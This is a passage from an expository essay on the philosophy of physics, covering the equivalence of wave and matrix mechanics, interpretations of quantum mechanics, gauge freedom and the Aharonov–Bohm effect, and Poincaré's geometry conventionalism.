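again with the conjugate of φₙ if it is complex. This map U is unitary: it preserves all inner products, and it pairs each wave function with exactly one list. It turns each operator A on wave functions into the operator UAU⁻¹ on lists. Two sets of operators related in this way are unitarily equivalent, and their predictions agree because

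⟨Uψ, (UAU⁻¹)Uψ⟩ = ⟨ψ, Aψ⟩.

For example, the oscillator state (ψ₀ + ψ₁)/√2 becomes the list (1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0, …). Its average position is ½(X₀₁ + X₁₀) = √(ħ/(2mω)). The integral over the wave function gives the same value.

The map leaves out statements that a wave function has a particular value at a particular point, which, as Muller notes, have no translation into lists. By the fourth check, this omission should not matter, because changing a function at one point changes no integral and therefore no prediction.

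Both theories had to change before this map could connect them. Matrix mechanics gained a space of states, and its matrices became operators that act on lists. Born and Pauli removed the cloud of charge from wave mechanics by reinterpreting |ψ|² as the probability density for finding the electron at a place. The detector to the right of the oscillator should therefore register a whole charge half the time. In February 1927 Heisenberg was still asking how positions could have probabilities in matrix mechanics, where positions weren't defined. Von Neumann's theory of operators provided the definition.

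Wave mechanics and matrix mechanics therefore fail the first check in their 1926 versions but pass it in their 1932 versions. Anyone who judges such a pair should establish which versions the proof covers and whether a revision removed something that one side had regarded as real, as happened here with Schrödinger's picture of the electron.

### The Stone–von Neumann theorem and its limits

The founders of matrix mechanics started from the rule PX − XP = −iħ1 and looked for arrays that satisfied it. That would be risky if the rule had several solutions with different physical consequences. The Stone–von Neumann theorem, named after von Neumann and the American mathematician Marshall Stone, excludes this under three conditions:

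- There are finitely many pairs of position and momentum.
- The operators are self-adjoint and satisfy the rule in its exponential form. With U(a) = e^(iaP/ħ), which shifts a wave function by a distance a, and V(b) = e^(ibX), this form is U(a)V(b) = e^(iab)V(b)U(a) for all real a and b. Operators from different pairs commute.
- The solution is irreducible, so no smaller Hilbert space inside the original one is closed under all the U(a) and V(b).

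Any two solutions that meet these conditions are unitarily equivalent.

The exponential form is needed because the original rule also allows systems that are not unitarily equivalent. A bead on a ring of circumference L, with positions from 0 to L, has position and momentum operators that satisfy the original rule for every smooth wave function that vanishes near the point where 0 meets L. But the bead's momentum can only be a multiple of h/L, while a particle on an endless line can have any momentum, and no unitary map changes the possible values of an observable. The exponential form excludes the ring because a shift by L brings the bead back to where it started, so U(L) = 1. Then e^(iLb) would have to equal 1 for every b, which is false.

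Quantum field theory violates the first condition. A field has a value at every point of space, and physicists treat it as a collection of infinitely many oscillators. One oscillator's lowest states at frequencies ω and 2ω have an inner product of about 0.971, so they are nearly the same vector. For 100 oscillators the inner product of the combined lowest states is 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05, and for 1,000 it is about 10⁻¹³. For infinitely many it is zero. The Hilbert space built on the first combined state then contains no vector that could serve as the second, and no unitary map turns one set of position and momentum operators into the other. The same happens with two free fields in infinite space whose particles have different masses.

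Two physicists can start from the same rules for a field and arrive at descriptions that are not unitarily equivalent. Whether they have different theories depends on what they count as a theory's content. For any finite set of measurements of limited precision, each description contains states that match the other's probabilities as closely as one likes. Physicists who identify the theory with the algebraic relations between observables can accept both descriptions as parts of one theory. If they instead identify it with a particular Hilbert space, they have to choose between the descriptions, and they cannot appeal to unitary equivalence, which settled the case of matrix and wave mechanics.

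## Interpretations of quantum mechanics

Von Neumann's quantum mechanics has two rules for how a state changes. Between measurements, it follows Schrödinger's equation. A measurement makes it jump at random to a state that fits the result, which physicists call collapse. The measurement problem is that instruments are made of atoms, which should obey the first rule, so it is unclear why a measurement should trigger the second. Pilot-wave theory and the many-worlds view solve this problem by dropping collapse. For slow particles, they make the same predictions, on assumptions set out below, but they disagree about whether particles have positions and how many worlds there are.

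### What each theory contains

Both theories keep Schrödinger's equation for change over time. For one particle on a line it is

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2m) ∂²ψ/∂x² + Vψ.

On the many-worlds view, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, this is the only law. It applies to instruments and observers as well as atoms, and the quantum state is all that exists.

Pilot-wave theory, or Bohmian mechanics, goes back to Louis de Broglie in 1927 and David Bohm in 1952. It adds a definite position X for each particle, and a guidance equation for how X changes:

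dX/dt = (ħ/m) Im[(∂ψ/∂x)/ψ], evaluated at x = X,

where Im means the imaginary part. For the wave e^(ipx/ħ) this gives the familiar velocity p/m. For a wave function with only real values it gives zero, so the electron in hydrogen's lowest state stands still. If there are several particles, ψ depends on all their positions at once, and the velocity of each particle depends on where the others are at that moment, however distant they are.

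### One spin measurement in both theories

Spin is a property of particles that loosely resembles rotation. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field and onto a plate. The field deflected the atoms up or down according to their spin. Suppose each atom starts in the state 0.8|↑⟩ + 0.6|↓⟩. The standard rule gives a probability of 64% (0.8²) for a mark high on the plate and 36% (0.6²) for a low one.

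The magnet splits the wave into an upper packet φ₊ and a lower packet φ₋. In pilot-wave theory the atom's vertical velocity is a weighted average,

v = (0.64|φ₊|²v₊ + 0.36|φ₋|²v₋) / (0.64|φ₊|² + 0.36|φ₋|²),

where v₊ and v₋ are the velocities that each packet would produce alone. Once the packets separate, one term vanishes at the atom's position and the atom moves with the packet it is in. Two possible paths can't cross, because each height has only one velocity at a given time. The atoms that start in the top 64% of the beam therefore go up. If the starting heights follow a bell curve, the dividing line is 0.36 standard deviations below the middle.

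The magnet did not reveal a spin value that the atom already had. If we replace the magnet with one that sends spin up downwards instead of upwards, the top 36% of the beam goes up and counts as spin down. An atom that starts one standard deviation above the middle goes up with either magnet, so it counts as spin up with the first and spin down with the second.

On the many-worlds view there is no X to select a packet. The plate and the observer join the superposition:

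0.8|↑; high mark; observer sees high⟩ + 0.6|↓; low mark; observer sees low⟩.

Traces of the mark in the surroundings keep the two parts from interfering, and each then develops like an ordinary world. Nobody sees a blurred mark, because each part contains an observer who sees a definite one. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, calls these parts branches.

But if both results happen, it is unclear what the 64% is a probability of. Counting branches doesn't help, since a finer description can turn 100 branches into 10,000, and Wallace thinks there isn't even an approximate fact about their number. He identifies probability with a branch's squared amplitude. Critics reply that this gives an observer no reason to expect the high mark more than the low one.

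### Quantum equilibrium and position records

Pilot-wave theory gives the 64% only if the starting positions have the right distribution. Imagine many copies of a particle, with density ρ. Since they only move around,

∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρv)/∂x.

Schrödinger's equation and the guidance equation together imply that |ψ|² obeys the same law:

∂|ψ|²/∂t = −∂(|ψ|²v)/∂x.

So if ρ equals |ψ|² at one time, it does so at all times. The assumption that ρ = |ψ|² is called quantum equilibrium. Without it, the theory's predictions differ from those of standard quantum mechanics. For example, if every atom started in the upper half of the beam, the first magnet would deflect every atom upward. Some supporters of the theory hope to find such departures from equilibrium, which would be evidence against standard quantum mechanics.

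In Bohmian mechanics, the guidance equation guarantees the right probabilities only for positions. The theory matches standard quantum mechanics on spin or energy only if every result is eventually recorded in the position of something large, such as a pointer or a mark. John Bell, the physicist who revived interest in the theory, argued that physics has to account only for observations of this kind. It must also be possible to model the instrument within the theory all the way to that record, and the wave packets for different results must stay apart afterwards.

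In July 2025, Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* mentioned a claim that the measured speed of particles tunnelling through a barrier contradicts pilot-wave theory. If these assumptions hold for that experiment, and standard quantum mechanics correctly predicts the experiment's position records, then pilot-wave theory does too. A speed inferred from those records need not be the speed that pilot-wave theory assigns to the particles.

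The particle paths in Bohm's theory are underdetermined. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) describes a class of guidance equations that no experiment can tell apart. For example, a particle in the lowest-energy state of a two-dimensional oscillator stands still under Bohm's equation. A rival equation can make it circle the centre without changing the distribution, because |ψ|² depends only on the distance from the centre. A realist about Bohm's paths therefore needs a non-empirical reason, such as simplicity, to prefer his equation.

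### Collapse theories and their tests

Another solution makes collapse a physical process that needs no observer. In 1986 Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed that every particle has a small chance of a spontaneous "hit", which multiplies its wave function by a narrow bell curve. They suggested a width of about 10⁻⁷ m and a rate λ of about 10⁻¹⁶ per second, or one hit per particle in 300 million years. A pointer with 10²⁰ particles would receive 10,000 hits a second. If the pointer is in a superposition of two places, a hit on any one of its particles localizes all of them. The silver atom would therefore remain in a superposition until it affected something large.

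This theory, known as GRW, is not empirically equivalent to the other two. Fraser and Vickers note in *Knowledge of the Quantum Domain* that the rate and width of its hits are measurable in principle, and that the hits would occasionally excite a completely isolated hydrogen atom out of its lowest energy state.

Interference experiments directly limit λ. A molecule with N protons and neutrons that spends a time t in a superposition escapes every hit with probability e^(−Nλt). In 2019 physicists in Vienna observed interference in molecules with about 25,000 protons and neutrons and a flight time of roughly 8 milliseconds. This makes Nt about 200 seconds, so λ can't be much more than 0.01 per second. This limit is still about 10^14 times GRW's value.

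Searches for radiation are far more sensitive, because collapses would shake charged particles and make them emit faint X-rays. For CSL, a continuous version of GRW, the absence of such X-rays puts the collapse rate below about 10⁻¹² per second at GRW's width, if the shaking is equally strong at all frequencies. An underground detector at Gran Sasso has also excluded the simplest version of Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose's model, which ties collapse to gravity. According to Wallace, experiments have already ruled out many collapse theories and may settle whether any of them is right in the next few decades.

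### Cushing's alternative history

According to *Orthodox or Dissident?* (2023), Bohm's main aim in the 1950s was to show that a consistent causal version of quantum mechanics was possible, and so that the orthodox view was not the only conceivable one. The philosopher and physicist James Cushing went further in 1994, arguing that physicists could have adopted de Broglie's theory in the late 1920s if events had gone a little differently. The orthodox view would then have arrived later and seemed a strange alternative to a theory that already worked.

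Cushing's argument is a good reason not to treat the popularity of the orthodox view as evidence for it. But the argument assumes that physicists who started from particle paths would have had as much success afterwards. The founders of matrix mechanics were already applying quantum theory to the electromagnetic field, and pilot-wave theory has had the most trouble with fields.

### Wallace on the colour of the sky

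Wallace (2022), in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined*, denies that pilot-wave theory and GRW are empirically equivalent to quantum mechanics. They reproduce it only for slow particles that don't emit or absorb light, so they can't be used to calculate exactly how blue the sky is, which requires a quantum theory of light.

The restriction excludes more than it seems to, because both theories also have to model the instrument. Pilot-wave theory covers the energy levels of an atom, but a spectrometer measures them with light. Electrons can pass through two slits without involving light, but the screen that detects them usually emits a flash. The original Stern–Gerlach experiment is one of the few that probably qualify from start to finish, since the silver atoms pile up until the deposit is visible.

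Wallace also explains why the theory is hard to extend to quantum field theory. The theory needs a variable that appears in an exact law and whose large-scale average gives the positions of pointers. For slow particles, position meets both conditions. But in quantum field theory, particles are only approximate. Physicists describe the same matter as quarks and gluons at high energies and as protons, neutrons and mesons at lower ones. Even an electron's effective mass depends on the energy at which one probes it, so it is unclear which mass belongs in the guidance equation. Using the measured mass makes the law inexact, while using the "bare" mass from the fundamental equations means that the particles no longer follow the |ψ|² distribution at low energies.

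Some pilot-wave models give definite values to fields instead of particles. Wallace doubts that the exact values of interacting fields would follow the classical fields that instruments register. He challenges supporters to calculate how electrons and positrons scatter, including the first quantum correction, and to trace the result to a visible record. He claims that no one has done this with any existing theory for even one prediction of quantum field theory.

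### Replies from pilot-wave field theory

Some supporters of Bohmian mechanics, such as Jean Bricmont, writing in 2016, hold that Bohmian models already recover all the predictions of the usual quantum field theories. In one such model, the wave function guides the particles, which are also created and destroyed at random. Wallace replies that these models leave out how masses and charges change with energy.

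Detlef Dürr and Dustin Lazarovici argue instead that relativistic quantum theory with interactions has no consistent exact formulation, so there is nothing definite to reproduce. Most physicists would answer that a field theory can be reliable at large distances without being exact at the smallest. Egg, Lam and Oldofredi, in *Particles, Cutoffs and Inequivalent Representations*, trace a related dispute between Wallace and Doreen Fraser to what counts as a quantum field theory.

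*The Point of Primitive Ontology* (2022) concedes that Bohmian mechanics in its current form isn't the fundamental theory, but argues that it has merit because it makes precise claims about matter in space, which could be true. Craig Callender treats the disagreement between Everettians and Bohmians as a trade-off between a theory's range, which Everettians value, and its explanatory power, which Bohmians value. His reply is weak because nobody weighs the simplicity of Newton's gravity against the extra predictions that general relativity gets right.

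I would be surprised if pilot-wave theory could pass Wallace's test soon, but failing it now doesn't show that no version ever will.

Wallace makes a strong case that the theories are not equivalent today. But his argument gives anyone who thinks many worlds can't account for probability no reason to accept it, because another theory's failure wouldn't solve that problem.

### Keeping what the interpretations share

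Fraser and Vickers think serious research programmes threaten claims to knowledge now, even if the programmes never succeed. They recommend believing only what is common to Everett's, Bohm's and GRW's theories. Their test case is the claim that the electron in a hydrogen atom moves between discrete energy states. The theories differ on whether the electron also has a definite position, but Fraser and Vickers argue that the claim can hold in all three if "electron" and "state" are defined broadly enough.

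Callender objects that the theories share little beyond what people can observe. In the textbook treatment of tunnelling, for instance, part of an infinitely long wave bounces off a barrier, but no Bohmian particle does. Fraser and Vickers reply that a realistic wave has a finite length, so a particle passes through the barrier or bounces back depending on where it starts, and these two outcomes correspond to the transmitted and reflected parts of the wave.

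This strategy yields modest claims and leaves open whether there is one world or many and whether the laws are deterministic. The hydrogen example also depends on the disputed field theories, because a perfectly isolated atom stays in its energy state, and changing that state normally requires a coupling to light.

### The 2025 survey of physicists

For the centenary of quantum mechanics, the journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published on the subject, and also invited people at a centenary meeting. More than 1,100 replied. Scientific American gives these shares for their favoured interpretations:

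| Interpretation | Share |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen, the orthodox view descended from Bohr and Heisenberg | 36% |
| Epistemic views, on which the quantum state represents only knowledge or information | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
| Pilot-wave theory | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics, on which states describe only relations between systems | 4% |

Among survey respondents, 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while the others considered it adequate or useful in some circumstances. Asked about the wave function, 36% called it real, 47% a useful tool and 8% a description of beliefs. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that views vary within every generation.

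Only about 7% of those contacted replied, so the survey may overrepresent people who care about the question. The labels are also unreliable. Among supporters of Copenhagen, 29% took the wave function to be real and 63% to be information, and some respondents gave answers that didn't fit the interpretation they had chosen. Of those who had worked on philosophy or quantum foundations, 20% chose Copenhagen, a smaller share than among other respondents.

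Smaller polls are even less informative. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) reports that in a 2011 poll of 33 participants at a conference in Austria, 42% chose Copenhagen and 18% chose many worlds. Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between* reports that nobody chose Bohm, and calls such surveys mostly just for fun. The 2025 survey is good evidence that physicists have reached no consensus, but hardly evidence about which view is true.

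### Why a map doesn't settle the matter

The unitary map between wave and matrix mechanics pairs each state in one theory with exactly one state in the other. The obvious map from pilot-wave theory to many worlds takes the wave function and particle positions, (ψ, X), to ψ alone. It has no inverse, because infinitely many positions are compatible with the same wave function. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (Dawid and Franzmann 2025) defines a duality as an isomorphism between two theories, so this map is not a duality.

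Norton's reasoning would make X a candidate for surplus structure, like absolute velocity. Many Everettians agree, because the wave function in pilot-wave theory still has both parts after the spin measurement, including the one that describes an observer who sees a low mark. If that part is enough to constitute an observer, pilot-wave theory already contains many worlds, and the particles only distinguish one of them from the rest.

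Bohmians reply that only particles make up matter. Absolute velocity doesn't affect the relative positions of objects, but X is where the silver atoms are, and on the Bohmian view a wave function without particles contains no mark. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a pattern in the wave function can be a plate or a person. More mathematics of this kind won't settle the dispute, because both sides already accept the same wave function and the same equation for it.

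Even the empirical equivalence of pilot-wave and many-worlds theories depends on interpretation. Van Fraassen's definition requires the observable parts of matching models to be isomorphic. A pilot-wave model contains one observable history, with either a high mark or a low one, whereas a many-worlds model contains both. The pilot-wave history is therefore matched with a single branch, and its probability with that branch's squared amplitude. Someone who denies that squared amplitudes are probabilities will also deny that the two theories make the same predictions.

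## Gauge freedom: variables that no measurement fixes

A voltmeter has two leads because it measures a difference in voltage between two points. The terminals of a small battery might be at 0 V and 1.5 V, or at 1,000 V and 1,001.5 V. Either way, the battery drives the same current through a bulb, and each coulomb of charge releases 1.5 joules on its way from one terminal to the other. Engineers usually call the ground 0 V, which is a convention rather than a measured value.

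Electromagnetism has a much larger freedom of this kind, which physicists call gauge freedom. The theories of the other fundamental forces have it too, so it matters a great deal whether the variables involved stand for anything.

### Potentials and gauge transformations

In classical electromagnetism an electric field E and a magnetic field B exert a force q(E + v × B) on a charge q moving at velocity v. Physicists can derive both fields from a scalar potential V, which in the battery is the voltage, and a vector potential A, which assigns an arrow to each point:

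E = −∇V − ∂A/∂t, B = ∇ × A.

Here ∇V is the direction and steepness of V's rise, and ∇ × A measures how the arrows circulate around a point. Many potentials give the same fields. As *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021) sets out, one can take any smooth function f of place and time and make the gauge transformation

A′ = A + ∇f, V′ = V − ∂f/∂t.

B stays the same because the curl of ∇f is always zero. E stays the same because the new term from V, +∇(∂f/∂t), cancels the new term from A, −∂(∇f)/∂t.

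For example, a uniform magnetic field of 1 tesla along the z-axis can be described by either A = (0, x, 0) or A = (−y, 0, 0). Adding the gradient of f = −xy to the first potential gives the second. At the point x = 3, y = 4, the first is (0, 3, 0) and the second is (−4, 0, 0). They differ in size and direction, but no measurement can distinguish them.

To single out one potential, physicists have to add a condition by hand, which they call gauge fixing. A common choice is ∇·A = 0, but both potentials in the example satisfy it, so it isn't always enough. For fields that vanish at large distances, one can also require A to vanish there, which removes the remaining freedom.

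One can write all of classical electromagnetism in terms of potentials, without mentioning the electric and magnetic fields E and B. *Gauge-underdetermination and shades of locality in the Aharonov-Bohm effect* (2021) points out that this gives the same measurable fields and the same paths of charged particles as the formulation in terms of fields. The two formulations are therefore empirically equivalent.

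### Potentials without a fixed future

The equations don't determine how the potentials change over time. Suppose there are no fields anywhere, and both potentials are zero until noon. Let g(t) be a smooth function that is zero until noon and then grows, and take f = g(t)x. After noon the transformed potentials are A = (g, 0, 0) and V = −g′x, where g′ is the rate of change of g. The electric field along x is g′ − g′ = 0, so there are still no fields. The potentials' values before noon are compatible with their staying at zero and with infinitely many other futures. The equations left the common velocity of the two bodies whose Lagrangian contained only their separation undetermined in the same way.

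Paul Dirac took this as a test of what is physical. *Why Gauge?* (Rovelli 2013) reports his argument that, if classical physics is deterministic, only quantities that gauge transformations leave unchanged can be physical. Someone who thinks the potentials are real can reply that nature is indeterministic in this respect, or that one gauge is the true one and some unknown law governs it. No evidence supports either reply, because the fields develop in the same way whichever potential is true. So in classical physics there is a strong case that the potentials contain surplus structure, like van Fraassen's absolute velocity.

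### The Aharonov–Bohm effect

Quantum mechanics complicates this. In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm considered an electron beam that splits in two, passes on either side of a long thin coil and recombines on a screen, where it makes bright and dark fringes. A current in the coil produces a magnetic field inside it but, ideally, none outside. The vector potential outside can't be zero everywhere, because its sum along any loop around the coil equals the magnetic flux Φ inside.

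The potential shifts the phase of the electron's wave along each path by (e/ħ)∫A·dl, apart from a sign that depends on the electron's charge. The difference between the two paths is

(e/ħ)∮A·dl = eΦ/ħ.

A gauge transformation changes each path's integral by the value of f at the end minus its value at the start. The two paths share both endpoints, so both integrals change by the same amount and their difference stays the same.

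If Φ is h/2e, or about 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ Wb, the phase difference is π and the fringes move by half a period, so bright fringes appear where dark ones were. The Earth's magnetic field, at about 50 microtesla, puts this much flux through a square only 6.4 micrometres wide. Doubling the flux to h/e shifts the fringes by a full period, and the pattern looks the same as when the coil is off. The experiment therefore measures Φ only up to multiples of h/e.

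Robert Chambers found the shift in 1960 with a magnetized iron whisker, but sceptics could attribute it to stray fields or to electrons that entered the magnet. In 1986 Akira Tonomura and colleagues at Hitachi addressed both objections with a ring-shaped magnet a few micrometres across, which has no ends for the field to leak from. They covered it with niobium, which superconducts below 9.2 K and then confines the magnetic field, and added a layer of copper to help keep the electrons out. Part of the electron wave passed through the hole in the ring and part outside it, and a hologram recorded the phase difference.

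The niobium also provided a check. The flux inside a superconducting shell is always a multiple of h/2e, because pairs of electrons carry the current. The phase difference should therefore be a multiple of π, which appears in a hologram as no shift if the multiple is even and as a shift of half a period if it is odd. At low temperature, some of the rings showed no shift and others showed a shift of half a period.

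This is very good evidence that the field in the regions an electron passes through doesn't determine its phase. The evidence doesn't single out one potential, since the predicted shift is the same in every gauge.

### Fields, potentials or loops

Realists have three standard answers to the question of what exists outside the coil, and each gives up something. Here, a theory is local if the electron is affected only by what exists where it goes. It is separable if the properties of a region follow from the properties of its parts and their arrangement in space and time.

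| What exists | Local? | Separable? | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | No: the field inside the coil affects electrons outside | Yes | Yes |
| Potentials | Yes | Yes | No, unless an unknown law selects the true gauge |
| Holonomies | Only in that the loop runs along the electron's paths | No | Yes |

A holonomy is the phase factor e^(ie∮A·dl/ħ) for a closed loop. Gauge transformations leave it unchanged, and it contains exactly the information that can be read from the fringes. The philosopher Richard Healey has argued that such loop quantities are what really exists. They aren't separable, meaning that the facts about the parts of a region don't determine all the facts about the whole. If the ring-shaped region around the coil is cut into a left half and a right half, every loop within one half has phase zero, whether the coil is on or off, but a loop around the whole ring has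 phase eΦ/ħ.

Caulton (2024), in *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology*, discusses a further objection from David Wallace. If two neighbouring loops have phases of 0.3 and 0.5, the loop around both must have a phase of 0.8. This rule follows automatically when the phases are derived from a potential, but someone who takes loops as basic has to add it as an unexplained constraint. Caulton defends the general principle behind the objection, that the basic things in an ontology should be able to vary independently of one another.

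Wallace's own proposal satisfies this principle. A charged matter field with one complex value at each point has a magnitude ρ and a phase θ. A gauge transformation adds ef/ħ to θ, so the combination

∇θ − eA/ħ

doesn't change. If ρ and this combination (with a matching one for V) are what exists, every quantity belongs to a point, and adding up the combination around a loop gives the Aharonov–Bohm phase, apart from its sign and whole turns. The proposal avoids all three losses in the table, but it depends on charged matter. Where ρ is zero there is no phase θ, and an electron's field has several components instead of one.

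### Removing gauge variables or keeping them

There are two general ways to deal with variables that no measurement fixes. Reduction rewrites the theory using only gauge-invariant quantities. Sophistication, a term Neil Dewar popularized, keeps the variables but treats models related by a gauge transformation as isomorphic, so that they represent the same situation.

For ten points in a circuit, reduction lists the 45 voltage differences between pairs of points. Only nine are independent, because the difference from a to c must equal the difference from a to b plus the difference from b to c. Sophistication assigns each point a number and counts two lists of ten numbers as the same if they differ by a constant. This method is simpler and needs no rule about sums, but its defenders have to explain what the matching lists have in common.

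For electromagnetism, sophistication has a good explanation of why gauge-related potentials are equivalent. We attach to each point of spacetime a circle of possible phases with no marked zero. Mathematicians call the collection of circles a principal bundle. A connection is a rule for carrying a phase from one point to its neighbours. If we mark a zero on every circle, we can write the connection as numbers, which are the potentials. Marking different zeros gives the gauge-transformed potentials. On this account, gauge-related potentials describe one connection, much as the Cartesian coordinates (3, 4) and the polar coordinates (5, 53°) describe one point.

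### Which maps between potentials count

The categorical test compares theories by their models and the structure-preserving maps between them. Weatherall (2015), in *Understanding Gauge*, applies it to the formulations of electromagnetism in potentials and in fields. If maps between models must preserve the potential, no map that leaves spacetime unchanged connects A = 0 to A = ∇ψ, where ψ is a varying function, even though both give zero field. In the field formulation, the identity map connects the corresponding models, because they are the same. The formulation in potentials therefore has more structure than the one in fields, though both make the same predictions.

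In an earlier paper, *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* (2014), Weatherall treats all gauge-related potentials as a single model. Each field then corresponds to exactly one model, and the two formulations are equivalent. Both papers stipulate that a model's empirical content is its field. Weatherall notes that the potential's status arguably changes in quantum mechanics.

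Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, consider a third option, in which every gauge transformation counts as a separate map. If f is constant, ∇f is zero and A stays the same, but the transformation shifts the phase of all charged matter by the same angle. This symmetry is connected with the conservation of electric charge, but it does not show up in the fields.

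| Maps allowed between potentials | Comparison with the formulation in fields |
|---|---|
| Only from each potential to itself, one map each | The potentials have more structure |
| One map between any two gauge-related potentials | The formulations are equivalent |
| Every gauge transformation, including constant ones | Inequivalent: passing to the fields merges different maps |

Nguyen and colleagues use "surplus" for what the third row contains beyond the fields. Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, reply that this is nearly the opposite of what philosophers usually mean by surplus structure. They borrow an example from James Ladyman in which billiard balls represent colourless gas particles. Painting the balls adds structure, because it creates differences between models that match no difference in the gas. Extra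 maps remove structure, which leaves more freedom in how to use a model. For example, any arrow on a blank sheet can represent north, but there is much less choice if the sheet already has lengths, angles and a marked direction.

By this reasoning the third formulation has less structure than the one in fields. Weatherall originally claimed to have proved that the connection and field formulations of electromagnetism are equivalent. He found the error when Nguyen and colleagues' paper prompted him to look again, and his corrected result is that going from connections to fields turns some distinct maps into the same map. So "gauge theories have surplus structure" can be true of the first row of the table and false of the third, and anyone who asserts it has to specify the maps.

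### Rovelli's two fleets

The physicist Carlo Rovelli objects that calling gauge variables redundant ignores how physical systems interact. His model is a fleet of N spaceships on a line, with the Lagrangian

L = ½ Σ (ẋₙ₊₁ − ẋₙ)².

Only the distances between the ships have a determined future, and the fleet as a whole can drift in any way. Reduction would therefore keep the N − 1 distances between neighbours and drop the positions. Now a second fleet arrives, with its own Lagrangian of the same form. With three ships in the first fleet and two in the second, the reduced descriptions contain 2 + 1 = 3 distances, but five ships have four distances between neighbours. The missing distance is the gap between the fleets, and the Lagrangian that couples them depends on how fast that gap changes. The original positions do give the gap, by subtracting a position in one fleet from a position in the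 other.

Rovelli concludes that gauge variables are "handles" through which systems couple. In the standard theory, an electron couples to the potential A at its location, not directly to the fields E and B. He adds that we can measure a gauge variable even though we can't predict it from the system's own equations. For example, a gravitational-wave detector measures components of the gravitational field that aren't gauge-invariant by themselves, but the field and detector together have a gauge-invariant quantity.

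In *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy*, Rovelli (2020) extends the argument to regions of space. Four cells a, b, c and d form a ring, and each of the four links has a variable that relates the phases of neighbouring cells. The only gauge-invariant quantity is the product of all four variables. If we cut the ring into the pairs ab and cd, we lose two of the links needed for that product. Each half then has one link and no loop, so neither has any gauge-invariant quantity.

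Rovelli is right that separate reduced descriptions can't be combined without adding something, but it is less clear that what is missing was ever a property of one system. A composite system has relations that belong to neither part alone. *The Meaning and Facets of `Symmetry' in Physics* (2026) argues that gauge-dependent variables are needed only if one insists on writing the coupling in terms of variables that each belong to one part. The combination of these variables is not gauge-dependent. In the fleet example, one can instead accept the gap as a new quantity that exists once there are two fleets. Wallace's ∇θ − eA/ħ is similar, since it belongs to matter and electromagnetism together.

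Bradley (2025) reduces the description of a pair of bodies to the distance between them. If a third body interacts with one of the pair, the reduced theory doesn't include the distance between those two. One can go back to the original positions, add the third body and reduce again, which gives the right result, but this requires the unreduced theory.

### Building a whole from its parts

Nguyen and colleagues give a different argument for keeping every gauge transformation. They think a field theory should be able to construct the field on a whole space by joining local fields where they overlap. Their example is the magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a net magnetic charge. No single smooth potential can cover a sphere around a monopole, because it would make the total flux through the sphere zero. Physicists therefore use one potential everywhere except at the south pole and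 another everywhere except at the north pole, and join them around the equator by a gauge transformation. The phase of this transformation makes n complete turns in one trip around the equator, and the flux is nh/e. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a theory needs the full set of gauge transformations to construct every monopole.

The Aharonov–Bohm ring makes the point more directly than the monopole, where the difference between the two potentials already determines n. We can cover the ring with a left piece and a right piece that overlap slightly at the top and the bottom. Neither piece contains a field, so we can choose a potential of zero in both. If we join the phases without change at the top and with a constant shift of eΦ/ħ at the bottom, a phase carried around the ring changes by the right amount. The shift at the bottom is a gauge transformation with constant f, which leaves the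 zero potential at zero. When we assemble the ring from these pieces, a theory that allows only one map from a potential to itself can't distinguish a flux of zero from a flux of h/2e.

Bradley and Weatherall accept that the theory needs these maps but deny that it therefore needs surplus structure. On their account, the formulation with fewer maps in effect marks a zero on every phase circle. Zeros can't be chosen smoothly all the way around a monopole, so that formulation fails because it has too much structure. They compare it to requiring a single coordinate system for all of spacetime in general relativity, which some models don't allow. Both sides therefore prefer the formulation with more maps and disagree mainly about what to call its advantage.

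### Boundaries and distant observers

Which changes count as gauge transformations also depends on whether a system is treated in isolation from its surroundings. In an interferometer with two arms, a constant phase shift in one arm changes nothing measurable inside that arm, but it moves the fringes when the beams meet. Similarly, the steady motion of Galileo's ship changes nothing in the cabin for the passengers below deck, but it does change the ship's relation to the shore.

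Physicists therefore treat transformations at the edge of a region with more caution than those inside. *Representational conventions and invariant structure* (2024) traces the modern discussion to a 2016 paper by William Donnelly and Laurent Freidel. They showed how a boundary obstructs gauge invariance and restored it by adding new variables, called edge modes, at the boundary. Another approach uses "dressed" quantities, which describe a state relative to a reference frame made of other physical variables. These quantities are gauge-invariant, so physicists can use them to describe the relation across the boundary without treating the potential itself as real.

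For an isolated system the boundary is infinitely far away, and the transformations that still act there are called asymptotic symmetries. Rovelli's example is a non-rotating black hole. In general relativity, a universe containing only such a black hole has just one solution for a given mass, so the hole's position and velocity are gauge variables. But a real black hole has a position and velocity relative to its galaxy, and we can represent these by shifting the solution, or setting it in motion, at infinity, where an observer could be. This is a reason to count asymptotic symmetries as physical for a star or a black hole, but not for a universe with nothing outside it.

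## Curved space or distorting forces

Poincaré's example, which Quine borrowed, is a world that its inhabitants can describe either as curved and infinite or as flat and finite. Philosophers have argued for a century about how generally geometry and force can be exchanged in this way. The question also matters to physics, because both Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's have versions in which a force replaces curvature.

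### Poincaré's heated disc

In two dimensions the world is a flat disc of radius R. In the version that Roberts (2025), in *The conventionality of geometry is merely incomplete*, describes, the disc is hot at the centre and cold at the edge, and its temperature at distance r from the centre is proportional to R² − r². Rulers shrink in the cold by the factor 1 − r²/R². The inhabitants measure a distance by counting ruler lengths, so their distance from the centre is

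∫₀ʳ ds/(1 − s²/R²) = R artanh(r/R),

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. They can also measure the circle at that distance.

| Position r | Length of a 1 m ruler | Measured distance from the centre | Measured circumference | Circumference ÷ distance |
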